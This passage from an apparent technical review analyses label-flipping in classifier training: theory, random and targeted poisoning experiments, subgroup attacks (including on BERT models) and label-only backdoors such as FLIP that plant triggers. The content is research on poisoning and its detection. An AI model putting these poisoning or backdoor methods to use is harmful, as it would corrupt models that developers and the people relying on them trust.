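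Accuracy stays at 99% while the boundary moves 86% of the way from zero to the inputs at +1. When the flip rate passes 49.5%, the boundary passes +1, the model predicts class 0 for everything, and accuracy drops to 50%. The drop is sudden because half the inputs are at a single point. If the inputs were spread along a line, accuracy would fall more gradually as the boundary moved through them. Log loss rises before accuracy drops, because the model assigns a probability of about 0.79 to an answer that is right 99% of the time.

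### When logistic regression cannot fit the flipped labels

The two-point model matches the flipped probabilities exactly because it has as many parameters as inputs, which most models don't. The sigmoid function runs from 0 to 1, but after random flips the class probability runs from ρ₀ to 1 − ρ₁. So a logistic regression model that fits the correct label probabilities exactly generally can't be refitted to match the flipped ones exactly if the inputs have more than two different scores.

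*Optimal linear estimation under unknown nonlinear transform* (2015) treats "flipped logistic regression" as a separate model with its own curve in place of the sigmoid. *Robust mislabel logistic regression without modeling mislabel probabilities* (2016) traces the symmetric version of this model to the statistician John Copas in 1988 and also describes a one-sided version. A developer who doesn't know about the flips will fit the ordinary model, which severely biases the coefficients, according to *Inference problems in binary regression model with misclassified responses* (2016).

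Even symmetric flips can change the bias and move the boundary. Suppose the inputs −1, 1 and 5 are equally common, the true weight is 2 and the true bias is 0. After 20% symmetric flips, matching the label probabilities would require scores of −0.99, 0.99 and 1.39. No straight line passes through all three values, so the model can only approximate them. With unlimited data, the fit gives w = 0.38 and b = −0.11, which moves the boundary from 0 to 0.30. The predictions for all three inputs stay the same, but the prediction for a new input at 0.2 would change.

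Whether this can happen depends on the loss function. Let L₁ be the loss for a given score when the label is 1, and L₀ the loss when it is 0. If the correct label is 1, the average loss after symmetric flips is

(1 − ρ)L₁ + ρL₀ = (1 − 2ρ)L₁ + ρ(L₀ + L₁)

If L₀ + L₁ is the same for every score, the last term is a constant and the flips only rescale the loss, so the same model still minimises it. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry, 2014) proves that this condition is sufficient. The error rate satisfies it, because every prediction is wrong under exactly one of the two labels. Log loss does not, because L₀ + L₁ is 1.39 at a score of 0 and 4.04 at a score of 4. Symmetric flips therefore penalise large scores, which is why the weight shrinks. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère,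 2026) shows that, under mild assumptions, the only convex loss that meets the condition for any number of classes is linear in the scores.

Ghosh and colleagues call a loss "noise-tolerant" if training on flipped labels gives the same accuracy on clean data as training on correct labels. They point out that the two trained functions may still differ. If a loss is noise-tolerant, then, clean-test accuracy can't reveal the flips, at least with unlimited data.

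Log loss lacks even this guarantee. In *An Average Classification Algorithm*, van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) describe an example by Philip Long and Rocco Servedio in which a line through the origin can perfectly classify three points on a plane. After symmetric label flips, minimising log loss over such lines gives a classifier no better than random guessing. The points were chosen to produce this failure, and the model has only two weights and no bias. A more flexible model could match the label probabilities after flipping and avoid the problem.

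The same mismatch affects a test for unequal flip rates proposed in *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (Poyiadzi, Twomey and colleagues, 2021). An expert supplies inputs that are equally likely to belong to either class (η = 0.5). Equal flip rates leave the probability of a class 1 label at these inputs at 0.5, while flipping only 20% of class 1 labels lowers it to 0.4. The test fits logistic regression to the training labels and checks whether the estimate at these inputs is further from 0.5 than chance would explain.

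Poyiadzi and colleagues list the logistic loss, another name for log loss, among those that tolerate symmetric flips, but it doesn't meet the condition above. In the three-input example, both classes are equally likely at x = 0, but the model fitted after symmetric flips gives it a probability of 0.47. With enough data, the test would falsely indicate unequal flip rates.

### Systematic push and sampling wobble

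Flipped labels can shift a classifier's decision boundary in a particular direction, and that shift remains however much data the developer collects. They can also make the boundary vary more with which examples happened to be in the training set and which labels were flipped. This variation shrinks as the training set grows.

A classifier that compares class means makes the difference easy to calculate. Suppose two equally common classes lie on opposite sides of the origin, and code their labels as −1 and +1. Multiply each training input by its label and average the results to get the weight vector:

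w = (1/n) · Σ yᵢxᵢ

The model predicts +1 when w·x is positive. Flipping an example's label reverses the sign of its contribution to w. Under symmetric flips, a share ρ of the contributions change sign and the rest don't, so the average weight vector is (1 − 2ρ) times the old one. When ρ is below 50%, the vector is shorter but points the same way. Van Rooyen and colleagues use this to prove that, with unlimited data, symmetric flips below 50% don't change this classifier's accuracy.

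They also give a guarantee that covers targeted flips. Suppose that every input has length at most 1 and every correctly classified input has a score at least γ away from zero. Then corrupting less than a fraction γ/2 of the training data, in any way, can't lower accuracy. The guarantee is useful only when the classes have a clear gap between them.

With limited data, the weight vector also has a random part that flips don't shrink. For example, suppose a classifier is trained on 700 points from two round Gaussian clusters centred at (2, 2) and (−2, −2) with a standard deviation of 1, which are as well separated as the first pair in the previous section. The useful part of the weight vector has length 2.83 × (1 − 2ρ), while the random sideways part has a typical size of 1/√700, or 0.038, at any flip rate. Dividing the random part's size by the useful part's length gives the boundary's typical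 tilt in radians, which is about 0.8 degrees with no flips, 1.0 degrees with 10% symmetric flips and 3.8 degrees with 40%.

A tilt of 3.8 degrees adds only about one error in 20,000 inputs here, even though the uncertainty has grown fivefold. Reducing the tilt to its original size would take 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as much data, which is 25 times as much at a flip rate ρ of 40%. By this measure, 700 points with 40% of their labels flipped are equivalent to 28 points with correct labels.

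Das and colleagues prove that this factor is unavoidable in a similar setting, where a flat boundary separates two classes perfectly. The number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to d/(1 − 2ρ)², where d is the number of features, and no method of learning from the flipped labels can improve on that. Cannings and colleagues find the same factor for the k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts the most common label among the k training examples closest to an input. Symmetric flips multiply the part of its excess error that comes from random variation by 1/(1 − 2ρ)² and leave the other main part unchanged.

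The number of features matters because each one adds a direction in which the weight vector can tilt. Suppose the two clusters had 1,000 features instead of two, with the same distance between their centres and the same 700 training points. The typical tilt would be about 23 degrees with correct labels and 65 degrees with 40% symmetric flips. The flips would raise the error from about 0.5% to about 12%, whereas they had no visible effect on it with two features.

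El Firdoussi and Seddik (2024), in *High-dimensional Learning with Noisy Labels*, prove a similar result for ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights, when the number of features grows in proportion to the number of examples. Flips shrink the average score of each class towards zero, while part of the spread around that average stays the same size. That part disappears when examples greatly outnumber features, so the classifier tolerates random flips much more easily when it has many examples per feature.

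Flipping labels in only one direction also pushes the boundary to one side. Suppose the model instead puts its boundary halfway between the average inputs of the two labelled classes. If a random 20% of class 1 labels change to 0, the average of the inputs still labelled 1 stays the same, but the average of those labelled 0 moves a sixth of the way towards class 1. In the two-cluster example, this moves the boundary 0.47 standard deviations towards class 1 and raises the error from 0.23% to about 0.48%. Collecting more data with the same flip rate would only make the boundary settle more closely on this wrong position.

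### Linear discriminants and rare classes

Statisticians first studied flipped labels in linear discriminant analysis, which fits a Gaussian distribution of the same shape to each class and draws the best boundary between them. Cannings and colleagues trace this work to Peter Lachenbruch, who showed in 1966 that the method tolerates symmetric flips when the classes are equally common. They prove that symmetric flips leave the boundary parallel to the best one however many labels change, but that it almost always ends up in the wrong position if one class is rarer than the other.

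The method goes wrong because it estimates each class's frequency, centre and spread from the labels. If 10% of inputs belong to class 1 and 30% of all labels flip, 34% of the labels will be 1, and most of those will be wrong. The inputs labelled 1 no longer form a single Gaussian cloud, so the formula for the boundary no longer applies.

Cannings and colleagues simulate this case with class centres two standard deviations apart. The lowest possible error is 7.0%. According to their formula, linear discriminant analysis has an error of 8.6% after the flips, even with unlimited data. The increase is modest, but the boundary has moved almost one standard deviation away from the common class. The model detects 16% of class 1 inputs, down from 46%, though it makes fewer mistakes on class 0.

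The damage came from the method's assumptions about the data. The flips were symmetric, not aimed at the rare class, and they didn't move the ideal boundary. In the same simulation, the k-nearest-neighbour classifier and a support vector machine, neither of which assumes Gaussian data, came much closer to the best possible error as the training set grew.

### Flips that depend on the input

The theorems so far assume that every label in a class has the same chance of changing. Cannings and colleagues also let the rates vary from input to input. The best prediction at x stays the same if ρ₀(x) + ρ₁(x) is below 1 and

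(ρ₁(x) − ρ₀(x)) / ((2η(x) − 1)(1 − ρ₀(x) − ρ₁(x))) < 1

Flipped labels move the decision threshold separately for each input, so the overall flip rate is a weak indicator of safety. If 5% of all labels are flipped, and all of them are in a group that makes up 5% of the data, every label in that group is wrong. A model that can tell the group apart from the rest will learn those wrong labels.

In *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) compared different kinds of label flips on artificial data with up to ten overlapping classes. Their small neural network tolerated symmetric flips until close to the theoretical limit. When all the flipped labels from a class changed to the same wrong class, the limit fell to 50% regardless of the number of classes, because beyond that point the wrong label outnumbers the right one.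 When the chance of a flip depended on the input, accuracy fell significantly at overall flip rates of only 10% and 20% in the worst case they tried. They chose that case using the known class probabilities, which an attacker or a careless annotator wouldn't normally have, so the result is better evidence of how much damage such flips can do than of how much they usually do.

Flips of this kind can reverse the sign of a weight. *Zero-Inflated Logistic Regression Models with Shared Design* (2026) proves this for data in which some positives are recorded as zeros, at a rate that depends on the same features that predict the class. Suppose 60% of inputs at x = +1 and 40% at x = −1 are positive. If 60% of the positives at +1 are flipped to zero and none at −1 are, then 24% of inputs at +1 are labeled positive, compared with 40% at −1. Logistic regression then learns a negative weight on x, although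 the true relationship is positive.

Wrong labels can also improve a classifier. Near the boundary, correct labels often disagree with the best prediction. Where 60% of inputs have label 1, for example, the best prediction is 1, but 40% of the correct labels are 0. If errors turn those zeros into ones more often than the reverse, more labels match the best prediction, and a model can learn the boundary more easily. For one such pattern of errors with five features, Cannings and colleagues calculate that the excess error of the k-nearest-neighbour classifier is 8% lower than with correct labels, whereas symmetric flips at a rate of 10% would raise it by 22%.

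## Experiments that flip labels and record test accuracy

With ten classes and unlimited data, a suitable classifier can withstand symmetric flips of almost 90% of its labels. Real classifiers can lose accuracy at much lower flip rates. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) tested three kinds of model on two standard ten-class collections of small greyscale images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). They trained on 8,000 images, tested on 2,000, and replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of the training labels with random wrong ones.

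Two of the models, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, draw flat boundaries between classes. The third, a random forest, combines the votes of 100 decision trees. The table gives their clean-test accuracy.

| Dataset | Model | No flips | 5% flips | 10% flips | 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logistic regression | 90.05% | 87.65% | 85.90% | 83.00% |
| MNIST | Linear support vector machine | 84.00% | 81.25% | 80.45% | 79.05% |
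| MNIST | Random forest | 94.75% | 94.20% | 94.40% | 94.00% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Logistic regression | 82.95% | 81.05% | 79.75% | 77.95% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Linear support vector machine | 76.65% | 71.50% | 70.05% | 70.65% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Random forest | 84.55% | 83.85% | 83.95% | 84.35% |

On MNIST, logistic regression lost 2.4, 4.2 and 7.1 percentage points of test accuracy as the flip rate rose. The random forest never lost more than 0.75 points (15 test images) on either dataset. Khan and Abusaqer used a single random seed, so differences that small may be due to chance. On Fashion-MNIST, the forest was more accurate with 20% of labels flipped than with 5%. Logistic regression's largest loss on MNIST, 141 test images, is too big to be due to chance.

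Zhao and colleagues point out that developers may notice label flipping through abnormal test errors. At the same flip rate, developers could notice it this way with the two linear models here, but hardly with the forest.

### Why the linear models lost accuracy

The flips in this experiment were symmetric and far below the 90% limit, so the theorems don't apply here because of the models and the amount of data. Logistic regression fitted 7,850 parameters (784 pixel weights and a bias for each of ten classes) to 8,000 images, so it could fit many individual wrong labels instead of averaging them out. Log loss is also not noise-tolerant, so symmetric flips could move the boundary even with unlimited data.

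The experiment doesn't show how much each problem contributed. Training on all 60,000 MNIST training images would help separate them, because more data would reduce the overfitting but not the loss function's bias. Logistic regression isn't always this sensitive. Yang and colleagues saw no noticeable decline with up to 30% of training labels changed.

A random forest is less vulnerable to flipped labels because each tree sorts the images into small groups and predicts the most common label in each. If 20% of the labels in a group of similar sevens are wrong, "seven" is still the most common label at about 80%, while each of the nine wrong classes has only about 2%. The most common label in a small group will sometimes be wrong, but the other trees group the images differently and can outvote the error. This explanation fits the results, though Khan and Abusaqer didn't test it.

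### Flips chosen to lower accuracy

An attacker who chooses which labels to flip can do more damage than random flips. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, simulated training in which several computers supply the data and one of them is malicious. The attacker sees the model's current parameters and picks new labels to flip in every epoch, or pass through the training data. They trained two-class logistic regression for 200 epochs, on zeros and ones from MNIST and on aeroplanes and cars from CIFAR-10. With a budget of 0.1% of the labels, the attack lowered accuracy by about six points. With 25%, some models did no better than random guessing, whereas symmetric flips at that rate would not move the ideal boundary.

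The 0.1% budget applies to each epoch, which allows five flips per epoch for the 5,000 aeroplane and car images. The attacker can choose a different five each time and make up to 1,000 label changes during training. Someone who poisons a label file beforehand can't choose flips in response to the model as it trains. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi summarise the result as sabotage by flipping at most 0.1% of the labels, but it doesn't show that changing 0.1% of the labels in a fixed file would lower accuracy by six points. They also left the pixel values unscaled, which makes training steps larger and gives each wrong label more influence.

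In El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's experiment with all ten classes, flipping a chosen 5% of labels in each epoch lowered accuracy by 10 to 19 points. Khan and Abusaqer's logistic regression lost about two points with 5% random flips. Choosing which labels to flip probably explains much of the difference, but the experiments also differ in their training methods and in whether the flips change between epochs. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi prove that their choice of flips is the most disruptive at each step, not over the whole run, so a more damaging sequence may exist.

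### The truck experiment

Dahme reports the most extreme result among attacks on a single class. With 48 truck labels flipped, accuracy stayed at 87.6% while the model classified 95.7% of test trucks as cars. With 96 flips, accuracy was 87.4% and the model classified 94.9% of test trucks as cars. Dahme lists a third condition as 192 flips, although there were only about 182 trucks to relabel. In that condition, accuracy was 86.4% and the model classified 95.7% of test trucks as cars.

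These percentages come from few recordings. The test set probably held only 39 trucks, since one of the reported percentages, 94.87%, is 37 out of 39. Dahme ran each condition with three random seeds and reports a 95% confidence interval of 88.4% to 100% for the main result.

Accuracy is also a weak measure on this dataset. A model that always predicted "car" would score 84.4%, only 3.2 points below both of Dahme's models, and would misclassify every truck.

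Random variation could hide part of the 2.6-point loss expected if the reference model had recognised nearly all the trucks. The models with 48 and 192 flips both got at most 4.3% of trucks right, so trucks can account for only about 0.1 points of the 1.2-point difference in their overall accuracy. The rest must come from the other classes, whether through chance or through the flips. Chance variation would have to be about twice as large as that 1.2-point difference to cancel the full 2.6 points.

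The size of the effect on trucks is also surprising. For an ideal classifier, flipping 26% of truck labels to "car" raises the probability needed to choose "truck" over "car" from 0.5 to 0.68. Only trucks with probabilities between those values would change class, so almost every truck would have to be that ambiguous to produce this effect. A small network trained on 182 trucks may be far from ideal, but it would have to be fragile to misclassify nearly all trucks because of these flips.

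Dahme's second experiment supports the same conclusion. Dahme again relabelled 48 trucks, but also stamped a bright square on their spectrograms, the pictures of sound that the network takes as input. The trained network called 94.87% of trucks cars, whether or not they had the square. A network that recognised trucks well could have associated the wrong labels with the square and kept classifying other trucks correctly. Dahme attributes the failure to having too few correctly labelled trucks left. But about 134 remained, so if that is right, the network must have been close to failing on trucks even with all 182.

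The simplest explanation for the flat accuracy is therefore that the reference model already recognised few trucks. Dahme reports that this model classified roughly zero percent of trucks as cars, but this is the only such figure in the label-flip results without a confidence interval. The experiment shows that a model can reach 87.6% accuracy while misclassifying almost every truck, but it does not establish whether the 48 label flips caused those errors.

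### Flips aimed at subgroups

Attacks can also target a group of inputs within a class, such as X-rays of female patients with pneumonia. Kulkarni and colleagues report that flipping 75% of the positive labels for female patients made the model miss a significantly larger share of pneumonia cases in that group, but they found no significant change in overall performance. The same happened with patients under 20, whose X-rays made up about 6% of the training images. These comparisons used five training runs, so a modest overall decline could have gone undetected.

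Damage can go undetected even when the targeted group is scored separately. Kulkarni and colleagues measured AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Neither group's AUROC changed significantly with 75% flips. This fits the theory that flipping labels at a fixed rate within a group leaves its ideal ranking unchanged but pushes more positive cases below the decision threshold. When every positive label in the group was flipped, the labels contained no ranking information, and AUROC for patients under 20 fell below the overall figure.

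Comparing miss rates between groups may not reveal the attack either. With half their positive labels flipped, patients under 20 still had a miss rate about 4 points lower than patients overall. With 75% flipped, it was about 5 points higher. At some level in between, the group's miss rate would match the overall rate, although the model had become worse at diagnosing these patients. A developer would need the group's results from a reference model to see the change.

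Small groups can be hard to attack. *Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) reports 1,626 experiments that flipped labels within subgroups of census records, online comments and photographs of celebrities. When two-thirds of a subgroup's labels were wrong, one of the higher rates tested, accuracy in the smallest subgroups fell by an average of only 4 points for comments and 9 for photographs. Dahme's result, with 26% of truck labels flipped, looks even more unusual by comparison.

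In medium-sized groups, the outcome often depended on the model. On one subgroup of 314 non-toxic comments about Buddhists, accuracy fell by 2 points in BERT Tiny, a very small language model, and by 82 points in the larger BERT Medium. A two-dimensional example suggests why. When the researchers flipped labels in one cluster, logistic regression's straight boundary hardly moved because correctly labelled points nearby held it in place. A larger neural network could bend its boundary around the cluster.

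The model also has to be able to distinguish the group from the rest of the data. For groups making up 3% of the training set, the largest models lost up to 80 points of accuracy on the targeted group in census records, about 35 in comments and about 25 in photographs. Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues suggest that the losses differ because the census data lists sex, ethnicity and education directly, while a network has to infer features such as age from a photograph. Even the 80-point loss would lower overall accuracy by at most 2.4 points if the group also made up 3% of the test set and accuracy elsewhere didn't fall.

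Earlier studies attacked clusters of similar inputs formed by an algorithm, which are easier for a model to learn than demographic categories. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020) reports that adding mislabelled points from one such cluster reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on that cluster to 2.8%. The effect weakened as the target group grew. Jagielski and colleagues similarly argue that collateral damage is low because a model can learn the wrong labels for a distinct enough group without changing its other predictions. In *(A)iSpy* (2026), a study of malicious code in machine-learning infrastructure, flipping labels only in the last two epochs redirected predictions for a targeted cluster, while accuracy on other classes barely changed.

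### Flips aimed at one input

The smallest possible target of label flipping is a single input. Even if that input is in a test set of 10,000 examples, changing its predicted class moves accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points. Label flips aimed at one input can lower accuracy noticeably only if they also change other predictions.

Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, estimated the fewest training labels that must be flipped to make a linear classifier give a chosen answer on a chosen input. In one example, flipping two of about 1,400 labels could make the classifier label a handwritten 0 as a 4. Finding the exact minimum is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every case efficiently, so they calculated upper and lower limits. Across 15 datasets, the average upper limit ranged from about 1% to 32% of training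 labels.

The definition behind these numbers requires only that some linear classifier fits all the changed labels and gives the wanted answer. Training on those labels may produce a different classifier. When Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues retrained, they got the wanted answer for only 17% of inputs on the digit data and 33% on the census data. The success rate was lowest, at 17% to 55% of inputs, in the five datasets where flipping an average of under 5% of labels was enough by this definition. It was at least 93% in eight datasets, but the average number of flips there was 13% to 32% of the labels.

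Those larger counts may be higher than an attacker needs. Since the classifier must fit every changed label, the count includes labels that a linear model would have got wrong anyway. Relabelling them makes the dataset perfectly separable, which may be why retraining succeeds so often. The upper limits are therefore too low to guarantee success on some datasets and probably higher than necessary on others. They show that a linear model's prediction for one input can depend on only a few labels, but not that two flips will usually change it.

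### Label-only backdoors

*Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) introduced FLIP, an attack that changes only training labels to make a model respond to a trigger, such as a faint pattern over a photograph. The attack success rate is the share of test images containing the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. In the main experiments, the goal was to make a network classify trucks with the trigger as deer.

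The table shows the results for ResNet-32, a 32-layer image network, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. One trigger was a faint wave across the whole image, and the other consisted of small patches in all four corners. Each figure is an average of ten runs.

| Labels flipped | Accuracy, wave | Attack success, wave | Accuracy, patches | Attack success, patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.38% | 0.1% | 92.52% | 0.0% |
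| 150 | 92.26% | 12.4% | 92.37% | 28.4% |
| 300 | 92.09% | 54.9% | 92.03% | 95.3% |
| 500 | 91.73% | 87.2% | 91.59% | 99.6% |
| 1,000 | 90.68% | 99.4% | 90.80% | 99.5% |
| 1,500 | 89.87% | 99.8% | 89.91% | 99.9% |

With the corner patches, 300 flips gave 95.3% attack success and lowered accuracy by only half a point. But results varied widely between triggers and networks. When the trigger was three altered pixels, even 1,500 flips gave only 29.9% success and lowered accuracy by 3.7 points.

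*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* reproduced the wave result in 2026. Over three runs, flipping 1,500 labels (3% of the total) gave 99.7% attack success and lowered accuracy from 92.6% to 89.5%. For three other pairs of classes, success ranged from 94.4% to 99.4%. Part of the success rate can be ordinary error. When trained on correct labels, the network classified 6.1% of dogs with the trigger as cats, but only 0.1% of trucks with the trigger as deer.

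The patch result did not reproduce. With 1,500 flips, the attack succeeded 32.4% of the time, compared with 99.9% in the original experiment. The new test used a patch in only one corner, so the two results aren't directly comparable. The reproduction supports a nearly perfect attack that lowers accuracy by about three points, but not 95% success with a half-point drop.

Of the 1,500 flips in the truck-to-deer attack, 1,297 fell on truck images. That is 26% of the class, the same share as in Dahme's main experiment, so the two results can be compared. Trucks are a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test set. Even if they accounted for the whole three-point drop, accuracy on trucks would have fallen by only about 31 percentage points, assuming that no other class improved. CIFAR-10 has far more truck examples than Dahme's dataset, and FLIP doesn't choose its flips at random, but the contrast again suggests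 that Dahme's network was already weak on trucks.

### Is a three-point loss flat?

A developer with a reference model can easily see a fall in test accuracy from 92.6% to 89.5%. The drop is about nine times the standard deviation between the reproduction's poisoned runs, and it means roughly 40% more errors.

Without a reference model, the developer sees only a score of 89.5%. Many harmless choices change accuracy by not much less than three points. In Jha and colleagues' experiments with correct labels, for instance, switching from ResNet-32 to another common network, ResNet-18, raised accuracy from 92.4% to 94.1%. A developer could look up what such a network normally scores on CIFAR-10, but no published score exists for a company's own data, so 89.5% might look like the best the network can do.

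A three-point loss in test accuracy can go unnoticed, even though it is too large to count as flat. Jha and colleagues describe the result for 1,000 flips as "almost no drop", although accuracy fell by 1.7 points. Their result for the wave trigger with 500 flips is stronger evidence for flat accuracy, because attack success reached 87.2% while accuracy fell by about 0.7 points. A developer would need a reference model and repeated runs to be confident that such a small difference was real.

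### What separates flat from falling accuracy

The table brings together the main results. Flip rates refer to all training labels unless it says otherwise.

| Study | Model | Flips | Change in accuracy | Targeted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and Abusaqer | Logistic regression, MNIST | 20%, random | Down 7.1 points | None intended |
| Khan and Abusaqer | Random forest, MNIST | 20%, random | Down 0.8 points | None intended |
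| El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi | Logistic regression, two classes | 0.1% in every epoch, chosen | Down about 6 points | None intended |
| Dahme | Small neural network, vehicle sounds | 48 labels (26% of trucks) | None | 95.7% of trucks called cars |
| Kulkarni and colleagues | Neural network, chest X-rays | 75% of positive labels in one group | No significant change | Significantly more missed pneumonia in the group |
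| Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues | Largest network, census records | Two-thirds of labels in a group making up 3% of the data | Down at most 2.4 points if other groups are unaffected | Accuracy in the group down by up to 80 points |
| Jha and colleagues | ResNet-32, wave trigger | 1%, chosen | Down 0.7 points | 87.2% attack success |
| *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* | ResNet-32, wave trigger | 3%, chosen | Down 3.1 points | 99.7% attack success |

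The change in accuracy depends less on the flip rate than on whether the model can fit the wrong labels without changing its predictions on the rest of the test set. In another experiment, Khan and Abusaqer stamped a small white square on some of the digits and relabelled those digits as zeros. At a 20% rate, logistic regression lost only 0.25 points of accuracy on normal images, compared with 7.05 for random flips, and it classified 98.8% of other digits as zeros when they had the square. The model could use the square to fit the wrong labels with little effect on unmarked digits. Randomly flipped examples share no such feature, so a model that fits them has to distort its boundary where ordinary test images lie.

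A distinct subgroup can work like the square, but only if the model is flexible enough to treat it separately. A flexible model can therefore be more resistant to random flips but more vulnerable to targeted ones. The random forest was largely unaffected by scattered wrong labels that lowered the linear models' accuracy by several points. When the wrong labels were concentrated in one group, larger networks learned them more readily than small ones, while a straight boundary hardly moved in the two-dimensional example. Stable accuracy under random flips is thus weak evidence of how a model would respond to targeted ones.

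## Networks that memorise wrong labels

Large neural networks can fit every label in their training set, including the wrong ones. When such a network still scores well on clean test data, researchers call this benign overfitting. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) describes an extreme case, in which a classifier gives the correct class to every input except the mislabelled training examples, for which it repeats the wrong label. If inputs vary continuously, a test input practically never coincides with a training example, so clean-test accuracy is 100%. Yet the predicted class changes at every mislabelled example, so each one is part of the decision boundary.

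A network's scores change continuously with the input, so when it memorises a wrong label, it also assigns that label to some region around the example. Test accuracy falls only if test inputs land inside these regions, but a small change to an input just outside one can cause an error.

### How much accuracy memorisation costs

*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) compares five learners that fit the same noisy labels. Each input is a number from 0 to 7 plus 16 random bits that carry no information. The correct class depends only on whether the number is at least 4. The recorded label is wrong for 20% of inputs with even numbers and 10% of those with odd numbers. All five learners fitted 99.9% of the 4,096 training labels, about as many as possible, because a few identical inputs had conflicting labels. The table gives each learner's excess error (how far its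 error exceeds the lowest possible) and a measure Nikolaou calls expressed information.

| Learner | Excess error | Expressed information |
|---|---|---|
| Memorise-and-smooth | 0.1 points | 0.007 bits |
| Random forest | 0.5 points | 0.045 bits |
| Gradient boosting | 6.4 points | 0.406 bits |
| 1-nearest neighbour | 12.5 points | 0.642 bits |
| Single decision tree | 13.1 points | 0.660 bits |

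Nikolaou's first learner is designed to be close to the extreme case. For any input it has seen before, it repeats the recorded label. For any other input, it takes a majority vote among training examples with the same number from 0 to 7. The training set covers under 0.8% of the 524,288 possible inputs, so the memorised labels rarely affect a new prediction. The 1-nearest-neighbour rule, by contrast, applies each wrong label to every input closest to the mislabelled example.

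Expressed information is the entropy of a learner's prediction for a given input across models trained on fresh samples. It is zero if every sample leads to the same prediction. Nikolaou proves that it is closely tied to the disagreement between two independently trained models. Expressed information ranks the five learners correctly, but it can fail when label flips are not symmetric. If someone flips the labels of 60% of one class in every sample, the models can agree with one another and all be wrong.

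Overfitting is "benign" if the excess error disappears as the training set grows, "tempered" if it settles at a fixed level, and "catastrophic" if the model fails completely. According to *Deep lifts* (2026), experiments typically find tempered overfitting in models that fit noisy labels. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, for example, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) changed a share of the labels in the MNIST training set to random wrong ones, then trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers on all 60,000 images for 200 epochs. Their results are averages of ten runs.

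| Flip rate | Best clean-test accuracy | Final clean-test accuracy | Wrong labels memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.6% | 98.5% | – |
| 20% | 97.3% | 85.5% | 97.9% |
| 40% | 96.5% | 65.9% | 98.0% |
| 60% | 94.8% | 43.0% | 97.4% |
| 80% | 86.3% | 20.0% | 96.2% |

The network learned the digits before it memorised the wrong labels. With 20% of labels flipped, it reached its best accuracy after about six epochs. At epoch 5 it still gave the correct class to 96.3% of the mislabelled training images. Accuracy fell as the network memorised the wrong labels, a tenth of them by epoch 11 and half by epoch 18. The final accuracies are close to the share of labels that were correct, which is roughly what a nearest-neighbour rule would score.

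Larger convolutional networks can memorise random labels with hardly any rise in test error during training. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,600 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, to which they added 1,400 pictures of cars with random labels. In small or shallow networks, the error on new cats and dogs eventually rose as the network fitted the cars. The larger and deeper networks reached their lowest test error only after they had fitted every car, and the error hardly rose afterwards. The pattern was similar when the randomly labelled pictures were of cats and dogs, so it doesn't seem to depend on the cars looking different from the other images. Because the study compares each network with itself earlier in training, it shows that memorising the random labels did no further harm, but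 it doesn't show that the networks were as accurate as ones trained without those labels.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová reproduce this behaviour in a kernel method, which makes predictions from an input's similarity to each training example. When inputs have many dimensions, the similarity splits into two parts. One part compares different inputs and is used to learn the general rule. The other makes each training example similar only to itself, so the method can fit a wrong label with almost no effect on its predictions for new inputs. If the balance between the parts is off in one direction, test error falls early in training and then rises; if it is off in the other, test error falls throughout but ends higher than it would at the right balance. At the right balance, fitting every label gives the lowest test error that any kernel in the family reaches at any point in training. Boncoraglio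 and Zdeborová do not explain how neural networks come to behave as if they had this balance.

Proofs of benign overfitting cover few realistic cases. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that almost all such results for neural networks require far more dimensions than training examples. MNIST, by contrast, has 784 pixels per image and 60,000 training images. Kondo's *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (2025) finds that even for linear classifiers, including a bias term adds conditions on the data, which are strictest when labels are wrong.

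### Why nearby inputs become vulnerable

Adversarial error is the share of inputs that the model misclassifies either as they are or after some small change of size at most r. A changed input counts as misclassified if the model gives it a class other than the correct class of the original. For images, researchers usually measure the size of a change by the largest change to any one pixel. Adversarial error is a rough measure of margins because it includes the correctly classified inputs whose margin is smaller than r.

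Sanyal and colleagues prove that fitting wrong labels can increase adversarial error for any kind of model. Suppose that most inputs fall within k balls of radius r/2, and that each ball contains inputs of only one class. If the training set is large enough, symmetric label flips will probably leave at least one mislabelled example in every ball. A model that fits all the labels misclassifies these examples, and every input in a ball is within r of one. All the inputs in the balls are then vulnerable to perturbations of size up to r, even those the model classifies correctly.

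In the formal statement, the balls together contain at least a share c₁ of all inputs, and each contains at least c₂/k. The flip rate is η, which in this section is not the class probability η(x) used earlier. If the number of training examples m satisfies

m ≥ (k / (c₂η)) · log(k/δ)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the adversarial error of every model that fits all the labels is at least c₁. For example, suppose that 100 equally common balls contain all inputs and that 10% of labels are flipped. With about 7,600 training examples, there is a 95% chance that every input is vulnerable.

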